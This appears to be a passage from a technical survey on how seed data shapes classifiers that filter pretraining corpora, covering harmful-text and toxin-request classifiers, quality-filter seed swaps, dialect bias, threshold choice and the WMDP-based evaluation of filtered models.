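A larger audit concerns a classifier for harmful text in general, which Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built for *Safety Pretraining*. The classifier scores web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and they used it in training the SafeLM family of models. The scale covers hate speech, sexual content, dangerous advice and much else, so weapons knowledge is only a small part of its target.

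In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the SafeLM classifier over a large collection of training documents, and it gave 1.0% of them the top score. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model from Anthropic, rate 975 of these documents again. Claude agreed with the top score for 2.7%, or about 26 documents, and gave 61% a score of 0 or 1. Typical false alarms included domain-registration records, chemical safety data sheets, lists of piracy keywords, search-engine spam and source code. Lower scores were also unreliable, since Claude reduced 85% of the 3s and 98% of the 4s.

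The 2.7% measures agreement with one other model, whose judgements can also be wrong. Because Minder and colleagues audited only documents that had scored 3 or more, they could not tell how many harmful documents the classifier had scored too low. The low precision mattered little for their purpose, because they used the scores to choose documents for added ethical commentary, and adding commentary to a harmless page has almost no downside. A filter that deleted the same documents would remove a lot of ordinary text.

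A low base rate explains part of the result. If the audit is representative, the classifier wrongly gives the top score to about 1% of all documents and correctly gives it to only about 0.03%. But the base rate cannot explain why the false alarms include domain records and data sheets in particular, so one has to look at the seeds.

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score web pages on a written scale and give a short reason for each score. They report 10,000 labelled examples in the paper's summary but describe a mixture of 39,000 in its appendix. The mixture has 30,000 pages from the web collection FineWeb and 3,000 texts from each of three sources that are more toxic: the forum 4chan, a set of machine-written hate speech, and a set of toxic comments. Most of the FineWeb pages are safe because many had already been through simple toxicity filters.

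The source of the seeds is confounded with their safety label, since nearly all the safe seeds are web pages, while many of the unsafe ones are forum posts and comments. A classifier trained on them could learn to treat short, informal writing as unsafe. But none of the typical false alarms in the audit looks like a forum post, so this cue cannot be the main reason for them.

The written scale is a better explanation for the domain records. A text that discloses personal information without consent can get the top score, and a domain record lists who registered a web address, often with a postal address and telephone number. If GPT-4o-mini applied the scale literally to a few such records among the seeds, the classifier learned to treat their layout as a sign of severe harm. In that case the classifier reproduced its labels correctly, and the fault lay in the definition or in how GPT-4o-mini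 applied it. The scale may also explain the piracy keywords, since promoting illegal acts can get the top score too.

Safety data sheets look more like a topic error. They describe poisoning, burns and explosions to help prevent them, so they share vocabulary with harmful text. Source code may have been rare among the seeds, in which case the classifier would have to extrapolate.

The training procedure probably made all these errors more common. Because unsafe seeds were scarce, Maini and colleagues gave them extra weight. For the larger versions of the classifier, including the one they released, each seed with a score above 0 counted 100 times as much as a safe one. Suppose that one in 100 of the seeds resembling a certain document is unsafe. Without the extra weight, the ideal score for unsafe would be 0.01. With it, the score is 100/(100 + 99), or just over 0.5, and the document counts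 as unsafe. A few doubtful unsafe labels on domain records could therefore outweigh many more safe labels. Maini and colleagues chose this weight because they considered missing unsafe text worse than flagging safe text.

The seeds therefore plausibly explain some of the errors, particularly the domain records, but the audit does not prove this. To test it, someone would have to correct those labels, retrain the classifier with the same weight and see whether the false alarms went away.

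Language models can also rely on accidental cues without being trained on seeds. Maini and colleagues tried several small models when choosing one to apply their scale. A joking article about a student's robotic sunglasses described the sun as a glowing ball that sends out radiation, and one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, gave it a 4 for suggesting self-harm and radiation exposure. Another gave a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets a 3 for illegal activity. The researchers often saw such errors in the Llama models and chose others. A developer who used a model like these to label seeds would pass its mistakes on to the classifier.

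### Requests to design proteins

Matching the hazardous and harmless seeds closely on source and style removes many accidental cues, but cannot remove them all. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, built BioSafe-Guard, a classifier that blocks chatbot requests to design toxins. Its seeds are 300 requests for toxins and 300 for harmless proteins, all based on the same protein database, so neither the source nor the type of request reveals the label.

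BioSafe-Guard caught 624 of 631 new toxin requests and wrongly blocked 3 of 300 harmless ones. The seven it missed concerned proteins that the database lists as toxins but that researchers also study for medicine, agriculture or basic biology. None used openly threatening vocabulary, and they were worded like legitimate requests. The classifier scored five of them below 0.02, so these were high-confidence errors. The three false alarms concerned proteins that have legitimate uses but come from a tick or disease-causing bacteria.

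These errors suggest that the classifier relied partly on words associated with toxins. If almost every positive seed contained such words, the classifier could fit the seeds without learning much else. Quan and colleagues argue instead that the errors are inherent in classifying text, because a single request does not always reveal what the person intends. That is true of requests, but it applies less to a filter for training data, which classifies a document by its content, all of which is available to the filter.

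The small number of false alarms is also less reassuring than it looks, because the test contained few harmless requests of the kind most likely to cause one, such as a request about an antivenom. Quan and colleagues excluded database entries with toxin-related keywords from the harmless test requests, much as WMDP's makers did with their retain corpus, and checked that the finished requests did not mention toxins or pathogens.

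A comparison in the same paper shows that classifiers trained on the same seeds can still behave very differently. Quan and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same 600 requests, starting from BERT-large, an encoder the same size as BioSafe-Guard's but not pretrained on biomedical papers. The two did almost equally well on the test requests, where the second caught 97.5% of the toxin requests and wrongly blocked 0.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers then used each classifier to screen the questions in a biology exam given to Gemini 3 Flash, a chatbot model from Google. The model scored 94.0% without a classifier, 93.2% with BioSafe-Guard, and 55.5% with the BERT-large classifier, which blocked a large share of ordinary exam questions.

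All 600 seeds are requests to design a protein, so they contain no examples of how to classify exam questions. BioSafe-Guard happened to generalize well to those questions, presumably because its encoder had already learned to distinguish many subjects within biology. The other classifier seems to have learned a rule closer to "this is about biology and does not look like a harmless design request". Both classifiers' rules fit the seeds, and testing on design requests could not reveal the difference between them.

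### When source is real evidence

A document's source can be real evidence of hazard, since technical knowledge about pathogens is more common in virology journals than on cooking sites. Whether a source cue is accidental depends on the documents the classifier has to sort. In Ling-Spam, topic is a misleading cue if the filter is meant for someone's personal inbox, but it is a legitimate one if the filter protects an unmoderated linguistics list, where messages unrelated to linguistics are more likely to be spam. Androutsopoulos and colleagues pointed out that their experiment could be read as a study of filters for open mailing lists.

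Source also has to predict hazard as strongly in the seeds as it does in the corpus. For example, a corpus might contain 100,000 papers, 1% of them hazardous, and 900,000 web pages, 0.01% of them hazardous. The odds of being hazardous are then about 100 times as high for a paper as for a web page. If 95% of the positive seeds and 5% of the negative seeds are papers, the classifier learns that the odds are 361 times as high and relies on source far too much. The seeds used by O'Brien and colleagues would make it rely on source too little in this corpus, since an original paper among them has only about twice the odds of a web page. But their web pages had all passed a keyword check, so the true difference between papers and those pages is probably smaller than 100-fold.

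Developers often know which collection a document came from, so they can account for source separately from the classifier. They can balance the seeds so that the classifier learns as little as possible about source, then estimate how common hazards are in each collection and adjust the scores accordingly. This makes the effect of source easier to see, and to change when the corpus changes, than if the classifier had learned it from the seeds.

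Even an accurate source cue makes some hazards harder to catch. The corpus in the example contains 1,000 hazardous papers and 90 hazardous web pages. A filter that removed every hazardous paper and ignored web pages would have a recall of 92%, but it would leave in all 90 hazardous web pages. If those pages explain in plain language what only specialists could follow in the papers, they could help an untrained person most.

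## What happens when seed sets are swapped: evidence from text-quality filters

The most direct way to measure the effect of seeds would be to build the same hazard filter several times, changing only the seeds, and compare what each version removes. Comparing existing hazard filters is a poor substitute because they also differ in definition, classifier and threshold. Developers have come much closer to this experiment with quality filters, which select good web pages for pretraining.

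A quality filter is trained much like a hazard filter, but it keeps the highest-scoring documents instead of removing them. Its developers collect reference texts they consider good as positives, take a random sample of ordinary web pages as negatives, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. For GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on the discussion site Reddit as positives, and a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as negatives. The filter for PaLM, a Google model, used similar reference texts, and the filter for the Pile, a public training corpus, used only the pages popular on Reddit. Nobody judges the documents one by one in filters like these, so "quality" means resemblance to the chosen sources.

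### Four reference sets compared

The clearest swap is in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM) by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind WMDP. For each of four reference sets, they trained a fastText classifier on 200,000 reference texts and 200,000 ordinary web pages, used it to score a large pool of web text, and kept the top 10%. They then trained a 6.9-billion-parameter language model on 138 billion tokens of the text each filter kept. Because every filter kept the same share of the pool, the seeds could change only which documents were kept.

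The table gives two scores for each model, CORE and MMLU. CORE is an average over 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Guessing scores about 25 on MMLU. The last row comes from a companion experiment with the same training settings.

| Reference texts | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-style instructions with answers, and explanations from Reddit | 41.0 | 29.2 |
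| Wikipedia, pages popular on Reddit, and books (as for GPT-3) | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages popular on Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No quality classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

Half of the winning set came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly model-written answers to instructions. The other half consisted of questions, each with its highest-rated answer, from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

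All three conventional sets produced lower CORE scores than using no classifier. Li and colleagues were unable to study how much scores vary between repeated runs, so the 0.8-point deficit of the GPT-3 mixture may be noise. The deficits of the other two, 2.6 and 3.6 points, are less likely to be. On this evidence, using Wikipedia as the reference text made the training data worse for most purposes, though it helped a little on MMLU.

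Replacing the best seed set with another lowered the CORE score by 3.5 to 6.3 points. Keeping 20% of the pool instead of 10% lowered it by 2.3 points, and having the classifier count only single words, not word pairs, lowered it by 1.0. Within the range the researchers tried, the choice of seed set affected the score more than either of these settings.

The researchers also tried to remove accidental cues before training. A "See also" or "References" heading appears in 90% of Wikipedia articles, so they deleted both headings to make the classifier rely on the main text. For the ordinary web pages, they used software that strips out menus and standard notices, and they suspect this helped for the same reason. Many other features of encyclopedia articles, such as opening with a definition of the subject, are harder to remove.

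Labelled test documents would not have revealed which reference set was best. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI researchers and students to judge 499 web pages as good or bad training material, with three people judging each page. They measured how often each filter scored a good page above a bad one. The best and the worst fastText filters both did so about 73% of the time. A prompted language model did so about 82% of the time, but the text it selected produced a weaker model than several fastText filters did. People are probably better at recognising hazards than at guessing what will help a language model learn, so labelled tests should be more useful for hazard filters. But two filters can agree with the labels equally often and still keep very different documents.

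### Why questions and answers won

The winning set may have done well partly because it consists of questions, as do many of the tests. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, examined how four quality classifiers ranked test questions that had leaked into the training data. Keeping only the 5% of documents that the DCLM classifier ranks highest makes leaked questions about 20 times as common. A 5% cut can't increase their share by more than that, so the classifier must keep nearly all of them. The team's own classifier, trained on different data, did not noticeably favour leaked questions.

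Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the high scores, though. When Li and colleagues found MMLU questions in their filtered data and deleted them, a model trained on the rest scored 52.7% on MMLU, compared with 51.8% before. More likely, the filter favours pages written like exam questions or tutorials, and training on such pages helps a model answer exam questions.

Nait Saada and colleagues found a similar pattern when they swapped reference sets. They used the same encoder, simple classifier and web crawl each time, and trained small language models on the text each filter selected. One reference set consisted of about 2,250 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science exam. The others contained hundreds of thousands or millions of documents. Models scored highest on ARC-Easy when the exam's own questions were the reference set. Using mathematical web pages as the reference set also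 raised the score, but it dropped when the filter became very strict, probably because the remaining text was too specialised.

A small seed set can therefore outperform a much larger one if it matches the test. This makes some good results for hazard filters less informative than they appear. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, derived most of their positives from the papers behind WMDP, then used WMDP questions to measure what the filtered models knew. A different seed set might remove more dangerous knowledge overall and still do worse when measured with those questions.

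### How much is topic and format

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) found a way to measure how much of a filter's benefit comes from selecting more of certain broad kinds of page. They sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics, such as health or history, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. This let them reproduce a filter's mixture of topics and formats without using its scores for individual documents.

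FineWeb-Edu is a classifier trained on web pages that a large language model had rated for educational value. Filtering training data with it raised a one-billion-parameter model's average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.2%. Copying only the filter's mixture of topics and formats preserved up to 84% of the gain. Most of its apparent judgement of individual pages could therefore be a preference for certain topics and formats, such as science over fashion or articles over advertisements. Copying the mixture worked much less well for the DCLM filter, so that classifier also responds to something that the 24 topics and 24 formats do not capture.

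Wettig and colleagues also found that topic and format are nearly unrelated across ordinary web pages, measuring about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (each determines the other). This supports treating form and topic as separate terms in the log-ratio formula, at least for a general web crawl. The two can still be strongly correlated in seeds from specialised sources, such as a set of virology papers.

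A standard algorithm then grouped pages by the numbers an encoder assigned to them. On the same scale, the groups matched topics at 0.46 and formats at only 0.13. This kind of encoder apparently represents a page's topic more prominently than its format. A hazard classifier built on one might therefore learn topic more easily than format as an accidental cue, whereas a word-counting classifier could learn either.

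### Whose writing passes as good

Reference texts also reflect the habits of the people who write them. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description. Their version correctly classified 91.7% of held-out text from the same sources. They used it to score 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. The articles belong to a single genre, and census data describe the area around each school.

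Topic had the largest effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored on average 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using words such as "I" or "you" subtracted 5. The reference texts may explain why pieces about politics and sport scored higher. In an open copy of the collection of pages popular on Reddit, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common were large news outlets.

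Newspapers also scored higher if their schools were larger or in wealthier, more educated or more urban areas. Each effect was small once the researchers had accounted for the others. For example, scores were about one point higher with a doubling of local home values, or with an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. But they tend to occur together, so Gururangan and colleagues found large differences in score between wealthy, educated cities and poorer rural areas.

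The same filter separated its two training sets very well but learned almost nothing about factual accuracy or writing skill, which most readers would count as quality. Across thousands of news articles, it gave similar scores to factually reliable and unreliable outlets. Its scores for English exam essays correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the student had answered. Essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience.

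In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar. The filters included rebuilt versions of the PaLM and Pile filters, and the DCLM classifiers with different reference sets. On web documents, 13 of the 16 were more likely to remove text in this variety than text in mainstream American English.

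Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is written in formal mainstream English. At least two of DCLM's other three reference sets gave the opposite result, even though the classifiers were of the same type and used the same kind of web pages as negatives. Changing the reference texts can therefore reverse which group's writing a filter favours, and the direction is hard to guess from the name of the source.

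The labels in this experiment are not very reliable, however. Deas and colleagues used an automatic classifier to find the documents, keeping those it rated at least 80% likely to be in the variety. When three native speakers checked texts from another web corpus, they found features of the variety in fewer than a third of those above that threshold. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Some documents the filters rejected may therefore have been junk that any sensible filter would remove.

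A second test used texts whose source was known. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured conversation transcripts over tweets and song lyrics, and 12 favoured tweets over lyrics. This test did not include mainstream English, so it can't confirm the first result, but it shows that the form of a text affects its score even within one variety of English.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

Comparisons between groups of writers cannot fully separate style from content, because different people write about different things. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz avoided this problem by instructing a large language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. They scored both versions with three filters for educational text, including FineWeb-Edu. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 for FineWeb-Edu and from just under 1.2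 to about 1.6 for the other two. With a pass mark of 3, between 5% and slightly more than 7% of the pages failed originally but passed after rewriting.

These filters all use an encoder, so sensitivity to style is not limited to classifiers that count words. It also does not depend on using Wikipedia as a reference text, because the seeds for FineWeb-Edu were web pages that a language model had rated against written criteria. To test whether the ratings caused the sensitivity, the researchers asked students to apply the same criteria to 100 pages. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had drawn these pages from those whose filter scores changed most after rewriting, so the model may have given them higher scores because of their style. It may also give higher scores than students do regardless of style, since the researchers did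 not compare these pages with others whose scores were less sensitive to it.

The equivalent experiment for a hazard filter would be to rewrite a harmless web page as a journal article and check whether its score rises. Even a careful written definition of hazardous text may not remove the preference for form when a large model labels the seeds.

### Mixed sources and new negatives

If each source of seed text has its own quirks, an obvious remedy is to use several. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, combined five kinds of reference text: highly rated web pages, instructions with answers, textbooks, model-written lessons and selected websites. They also tested candidate texts before using them as seeds. They made the candidates 30% of the data in a short final stage of training for a nearly trained language model, and kept the texts that improved its test scores. Each trial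 took about 110 hours on one high-end chip, compared with 1,200 for training a similar model from scratch.

A model trained on pages their filter selected averaged 45.9% on nine English tests, compared with 44.6% for pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu and 42.3% for unfiltered pages. This is weaker evidence about seeds than the DCLM comparison, because the two filters also use different types of classifier and different negative examples.

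Wang and colleagues retrained their own classifier with updated seeds without changing its design. They added documents that the previous version had classified, so some seeds came from the filter's own output. The first round raised the average from 44.8% to 45.9%, and the next lowered it to 45.7%. They concluded that improvement depends mainly on choosing good seeds at the start. A classifier that labels its own training data is unlikely to learn to recognize a kind of document that it already misclassifies with high confidence.

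More varied seeds may have reduced accidental reliance on document length. FineWeb-Edu tended to select documents longer than those in the original corpus, while the new filter selected documents close to the original length. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models give short texts low ratings and that the classifier learns this bias from them. The new filter had seeds from other sources as well, but it also used a different type of classifier, which may have contributed to the difference in length.

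The effect of negatives alone is harder to establish from these studies. Wang and colleagues drew their English negatives from five web corpora and report that this variety made the classifier work better on unfamiliar text. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a paper on a family of small language models, makes the same claim. Wang and colleagues' evidence is a test of their finished filter on a different web collection, where the average score rose from 45.6% to 47.3%, compared with 46.6% for a rival filter. But this filter also had new reference texts, so we can't tell from the result how much the negatives contributed.

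Developers can also train separate classifiers on different seeds and combine their decisions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, keeping only the pages that several classifiers approved raised the average from 45.9% to 46.3%. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another training corpus, also uses two fastText classifiers, one trained with DCLM's reference texts and the other with model-written and educational texts. In a hazard filter, the equivalent rule would remove a document if any classifier flagged it. This would help catch hazards that one seed set misses, but the filter would also accumulate false alarms from every classifier.

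### From quality to hazard

Hazard classifiers also learn from two sets of documents, so they should be open to the same mistakes as quality filters. A quality filter that learns to recognise polished, formal prose keeps it, but a hazard filter trained on journal papers may remove it. The hazard filter would then remove more harmless text by researchers and professional writers than by people who write casually.

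The two kinds of filter can also affect each other, since developers often use both on the same corpus. A quality filter like DCLM's favours clear answers to questions and simple explanations. A hazard filter trained on papers is likely to miss dangerous information in that form, and the quality filter would then make the missed pages a larger share of the training data. A quality filter modelled on Wikipedia or news might discard many of those pages for being too informal. These predictions are based on the two sets of seeds, and none of these experiments tested them.

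A four-point drop in a quality filter's average exam score after a seed swap can't be used to predict how much recall a hazard filter would lose from a similar swap. Most of the swaps were also tested with classifiers that count words or fit a simple formula to an encoder's output, and a fine-tuned encoder could respond differently.

Quality is also a matter of degree, and acceptable pages are plentiful, so a quality filter can miss many of them and still supply enough training data. Suppose a million web pages include 300,000 good ones, and a developer needs 100,000. If poorly chosen seeds make the filter overlook half of the good pages, 150,000 are still available. A hazard filter that overlooks half of the 1,000 hazardous pages in the same million, however, leaves 500 of them in the training data.

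Quality filters are usually judged by a model's average exam scores, which 500 pages in a million would hardly change. Those pages could have a much larger effect on the model's dangerous knowledge, particularly if they explain something the rest of the corpus leaves out.

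## What a threshold can and cannot repair

Moving the threshold is the easiest way to change a hazard filter, because the developer does not have to relabel any seeds or retrain the classifier. Lowering the threshold removes more documents, but moving it in either direction does not change the ranking the classifier learned from the seeds. In the three-pile example, with ordinary web pages as negatives, a harmless virology paper scored 0.997 and a hazardous web page scored 0.39, so any threshold that removes the page also removes the paper.

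### The same filter on seeds and on a web crawl

At any threshold, precision depends on the base rate. Suppose a threshold gives a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 2% of harmless documents. The table applies these rates to a set of documents that is 34% positive, like the training seeds O'Brien and colleagues used, and to a web crawl in which one document in a thousand is hazardous.

| | Mix of the seeds | Web crawl |
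|---|---|---|
| Documents | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hazardous documents flagged | 3,230 | 950 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 132 | 19,980 |
| Precision | 96% | 4.5% |

The filter removes about 2% of the crawl, which would be a small loss if its mistakes were spread evenly across subjects, but they usually fall on text that resembles the positives. If the crawl contains 30,000 harmless documents on biology and medicine and the filter wrongly removes 15,000 of them, the model loses half of what it could have read about those subjects, which the 2% average doesn't show.

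### Correcting for the base rate

The prior term in the scoring formula depends only on the sizes of the two piles, so a developer can replace it with the base rate of the corpus:

corrected odds = odds from the classifier × (odds of hazard in the corpus / odds of hazard in the seeds)

The seeds contain 67,517 positives and 130,667 negatives, so the odds of a positive are about 0.52. In a crawl with one hazardous document in a thousand, they are about 0.001, so the correction divides all odds by about 516. A document that scored 0.9 (odds of 9) then has a 1.7% chance of being hazardous. A document needs an original score of 0.998 to have an even chance of being hazardous.

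Correcting every score and removing documents above 0.5 removes the same documents as leaving the scores alone and removing those above 0.998. Correcting the prior is therefore equivalent to moving the threshold, and it leaves accidental cues in place. If the classifier learned from the seeds that being a research paper multiplies the odds of hazard by 19, a paper still has 19 times the odds of an otherwise identical web page after the correction, because the correction divides both odds by 516.

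Adjusting each source's scores separately can cancel a cue of this kind, but the developer has to know the size of the cue and which documents have it. A crawl may record which website a page came from, but not whether the page sounds like a lecture.

The corrected score is also a true probability only if the hazardous documents in the crawl resemble the positive seeds.

### The thresholds in Deep Ignorance

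O'Brien and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the annealing data, the text used in the final stage of training. They deliberately did little tuning to avoid fitting the filter too closely to their tests. They also built a version with a threshold of 0.5, which removed 2.02% of the annealing documents and 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

The threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96% of the documents. A threshold of 0.5 would have kept about three fifths of those, or 2.6 million, because the classifier scored each of them as more likely harmless than hazardous.

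Dividing the odds by 516 would be wrong for this classifier, because it scored only documents that the keyword list had flagged, and hazards are much more common among those. The list had also flagged its web seeds, and Llama had labelled about 11% of them positive. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, which is 11% of the 8.42% that the list flagged. This agreement suggests that its scores for web pages were roughly right as probabilities, at least by the standard of Llama's labels.

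O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained on data filtered at a threshold of 0.5 but left it out of their main tests, so their results do not isolate the effect of the lower threshold on what a model learns.

### What the filtered models knew

The team compared the keyword list alone with the list followed by the classifier at a threshold of 0.0105, training each model on 550 billion tokens. They measured proxy knowledge with two versions of the WMDP biology exam, because the original was so easy to guess that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. For the multiple-choice version, they removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. The cloze version doesn't show the model the options and counts whichever option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing scores about 25% on both.

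| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average proxy knowledge | Average general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 57.4% |
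| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 56.2% |

The unfiltered model scored 14.7 points above guessing on the proxy tests. Filtering with keywords alone reduced this to 4.9 points, and using the classifier in both stages reduced it to 5.5. Both methods removed about two thirds of the measured knowledge. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice exams does not explain the drop, because training a filtered model on nearly 100,000 such questions raised its score by only two points, the same gain as for the unfiltered model.

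Coarse filters worked on these measures. By Llama's labels, only about one in nine of the pretraining documents that the keyword list removed was a true positive, yet the general score fell by just half a point. The classifier, with its 198,184 carefully assembled seeds, barely changed proxy knowledge.

Its apparent benefit to general ability is also less certain than the averages suggest. Most of it comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Without LAMBADA, the averages of all five models lie between 58.3% and 59.2%. The paper also reports two different LAMBADA scores for the unfiltered model, 47.1% and 51.9%, so a difference of a few points on this test is weak evidence of a benefit.

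The team also took steps to limit the harm from removing so much text. It repeated a little of the filtered models' data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. When the classifier reviewed the annealing data, the team replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text similar. A developer who deleted the same documents without replacing them might see more harm.

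The general tests were not designed to detect damage close to the boundary. Three of the four measure everyday reasoning and reading. The fourth, MMLU, covers 57 subjects, so a 20-point fall in virology would lower its average by about a third of a point if every subject counted equally. The team also reported a biology score based on high-school and college biology. It left out virology and medical genetics, the harmless subjects that a coarse filter would damage most, because they overlap with WMDP.

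### What the exam would miss

A more serious limitation of the proxy tests is that the exam, the keyword list and most of the positives come from the same papers. So does the text the team used to try to restore the lost knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the 1,000 questions in the team's second exam, which tested whether models could use information in a prompt, from abstracts of those papers. A filter that had learned to recognise documents resembling this collection would do well on all of these tests.

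Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 hazardous documents, 800 on the exam's subjects and 200 on others. If a filter catches 95% of the first group and 10% of the second, its recall is 78%. The exam would reflect only the 95%, since it has no questions on the second group's subjects. Lowering the threshold until the exam score fell to the level of guessing would still not show how many documents in the second group the filter misses.

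The results are still evidence that the filter generalised beyond papers to other forms of writing about the exam's subjects. The pretraining data consisted of web pages, and a model trained on the filtered version scored much lower on the exam. The filter must therefore have removed many of the pages that contained the tested facts, including some that were not papers. The results don't show whether it generalised to other subjects.

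### Random errors and biased seeds

Rathi and Radford measured how much classification errors weaken a filter for medical text. They expressed a filter's strength as a slowdown, which is how many times more computation a model trained on filtered data needs to predict medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, while removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30 times.

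They then randomly flipped some of the decisions of their best token classifier, which disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate to about 19%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors mattered less and less. One reason may be that a good filter lets so little through. If a filter catches 95% of medical tokens, flipping a tenth of its decisions nearly triples the share that reaches the model, from 5% to 14%.

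No threshold can undo these flips, because they happen after the classifier has scored the text. Random mistakes in the labels of the seeds are less damaging. If each label has a probability r of being wrong, regardless of the document, an ideal classifier that would have given a score of s gives this score instead:

new score = r + (1 − 2r) × s

When 10% of the labels are wrong, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.26. The documents stay in the same order as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so a developer with enough seeds can make up for the mistakes by moving the threshold.

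Biased seeds do change the order in which the classifier ranks documents, as with the earlier example of hazardous forum threads that almost never get a label. Lowering the threshold removes such threads only after it has removed a great deal of harmless text. The overall share of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the damage. A seed set with 10% of its labels wrong at random may produce a usable filter, while a set with 1% wrong may produce one that misses an entire kind of document if all the mistakes concern that kind.

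Rathi and Radford normally chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall, but they also tried very low thresholds. They removed larger and larger shares of the tokens and trained models of increasing size on the rest. In large enough models, heavier filtering came closer to the goal of poor medical ability and good ability elsewhere, though it made the models somewhat worse at everything. Suppose a lower threshold raises the share of medical text removed from 90% to 99%, and the share of other text removed from 5% to 50%. The remaining medical text shrinks tenfold, while the remaining other text shrinks by only about half, a loss that large models can tolerate because they learn more efficiently.

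They conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter. Their evidence is indirect, since they lowered the threshold of their best classifier and did not repeat the experiment with a poor one. The conclusion also depends on hazardous text generally scoring higher than other text, which biased seeds can prevent for some kinds of document.

The filter could also be less effective for larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. Such a model might therefore learn from a few hazardous documents in a huge harmless corpus. Rathi and Radford raise the same possibility for models larger than the ones they trained.

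In their last experiment on labels, they tested whether a classifier can become better than the labels it learns from. They trained a weak classifier on top of a very small language model, used it to label more text, and trained a stronger classifier on those labels. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when the labels applied to individual tokens, but was consistently worse than the weak one when they applied to whole documents. Token classifiers also lost only a little accuracy with coarse labels, where every token took the label of the document or sentence it came from.

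Most hazard filters classify whole documents, so their developers cannot count on a stronger encoder to correct the labeller's mistakes. The result for tokens may not hold for biased seeds either. The weak classifier made errors because it was small and had little training data, and such errors may be too irregular for a stronger classifier to reproduce. An error that follows a simple rule, such as labelling every virology paper hazardous, is easy to reproduce, and a stronger classifier would probably learn it more reliably than a weak one.

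### How wide the boundary should be

Developers disagree about how much harmless knowledge a filter has to remove along with the hazardous kind. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had considered filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided against relying on it. Removing only very specific information had fairly small effects on what models could do in these areas. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei expected that improving them would require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models get better at looking things up.

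O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much and measured little loss. One team member replied to Wei that the account left out details needed to judge it, such as how elaborate the filters were, whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, and what kinds of tests it used. Without such details, nobody outside the company can tell whether narrow filtering failed because the idea is unsound or because the classifier missed too much.

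The results of O'Brien and colleagues do not resolve Wei's concern about science. Their unfiltered model scored only 45% on MMLU, so it had little advanced biology to lose. MMLU's school and college questions are also a poor measure of a model's value to a working virologist. O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard tests do not detect.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic falls between the two positions. Chen and colleagues filtered at several thresholds and chose 0.939, which lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% without a significant loss on any of their harmless tests. This drop removed a third of the model's margin over guessing, compared with two thirds for O'Brien and colleagues. When they filtered too aggressively, the main losses were in ordinary chemistry and biology, as Wei's account would suggest. The thresholds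 0.939 and 0.0105 can't be compared directly because the scores come from classifiers with different seeds.

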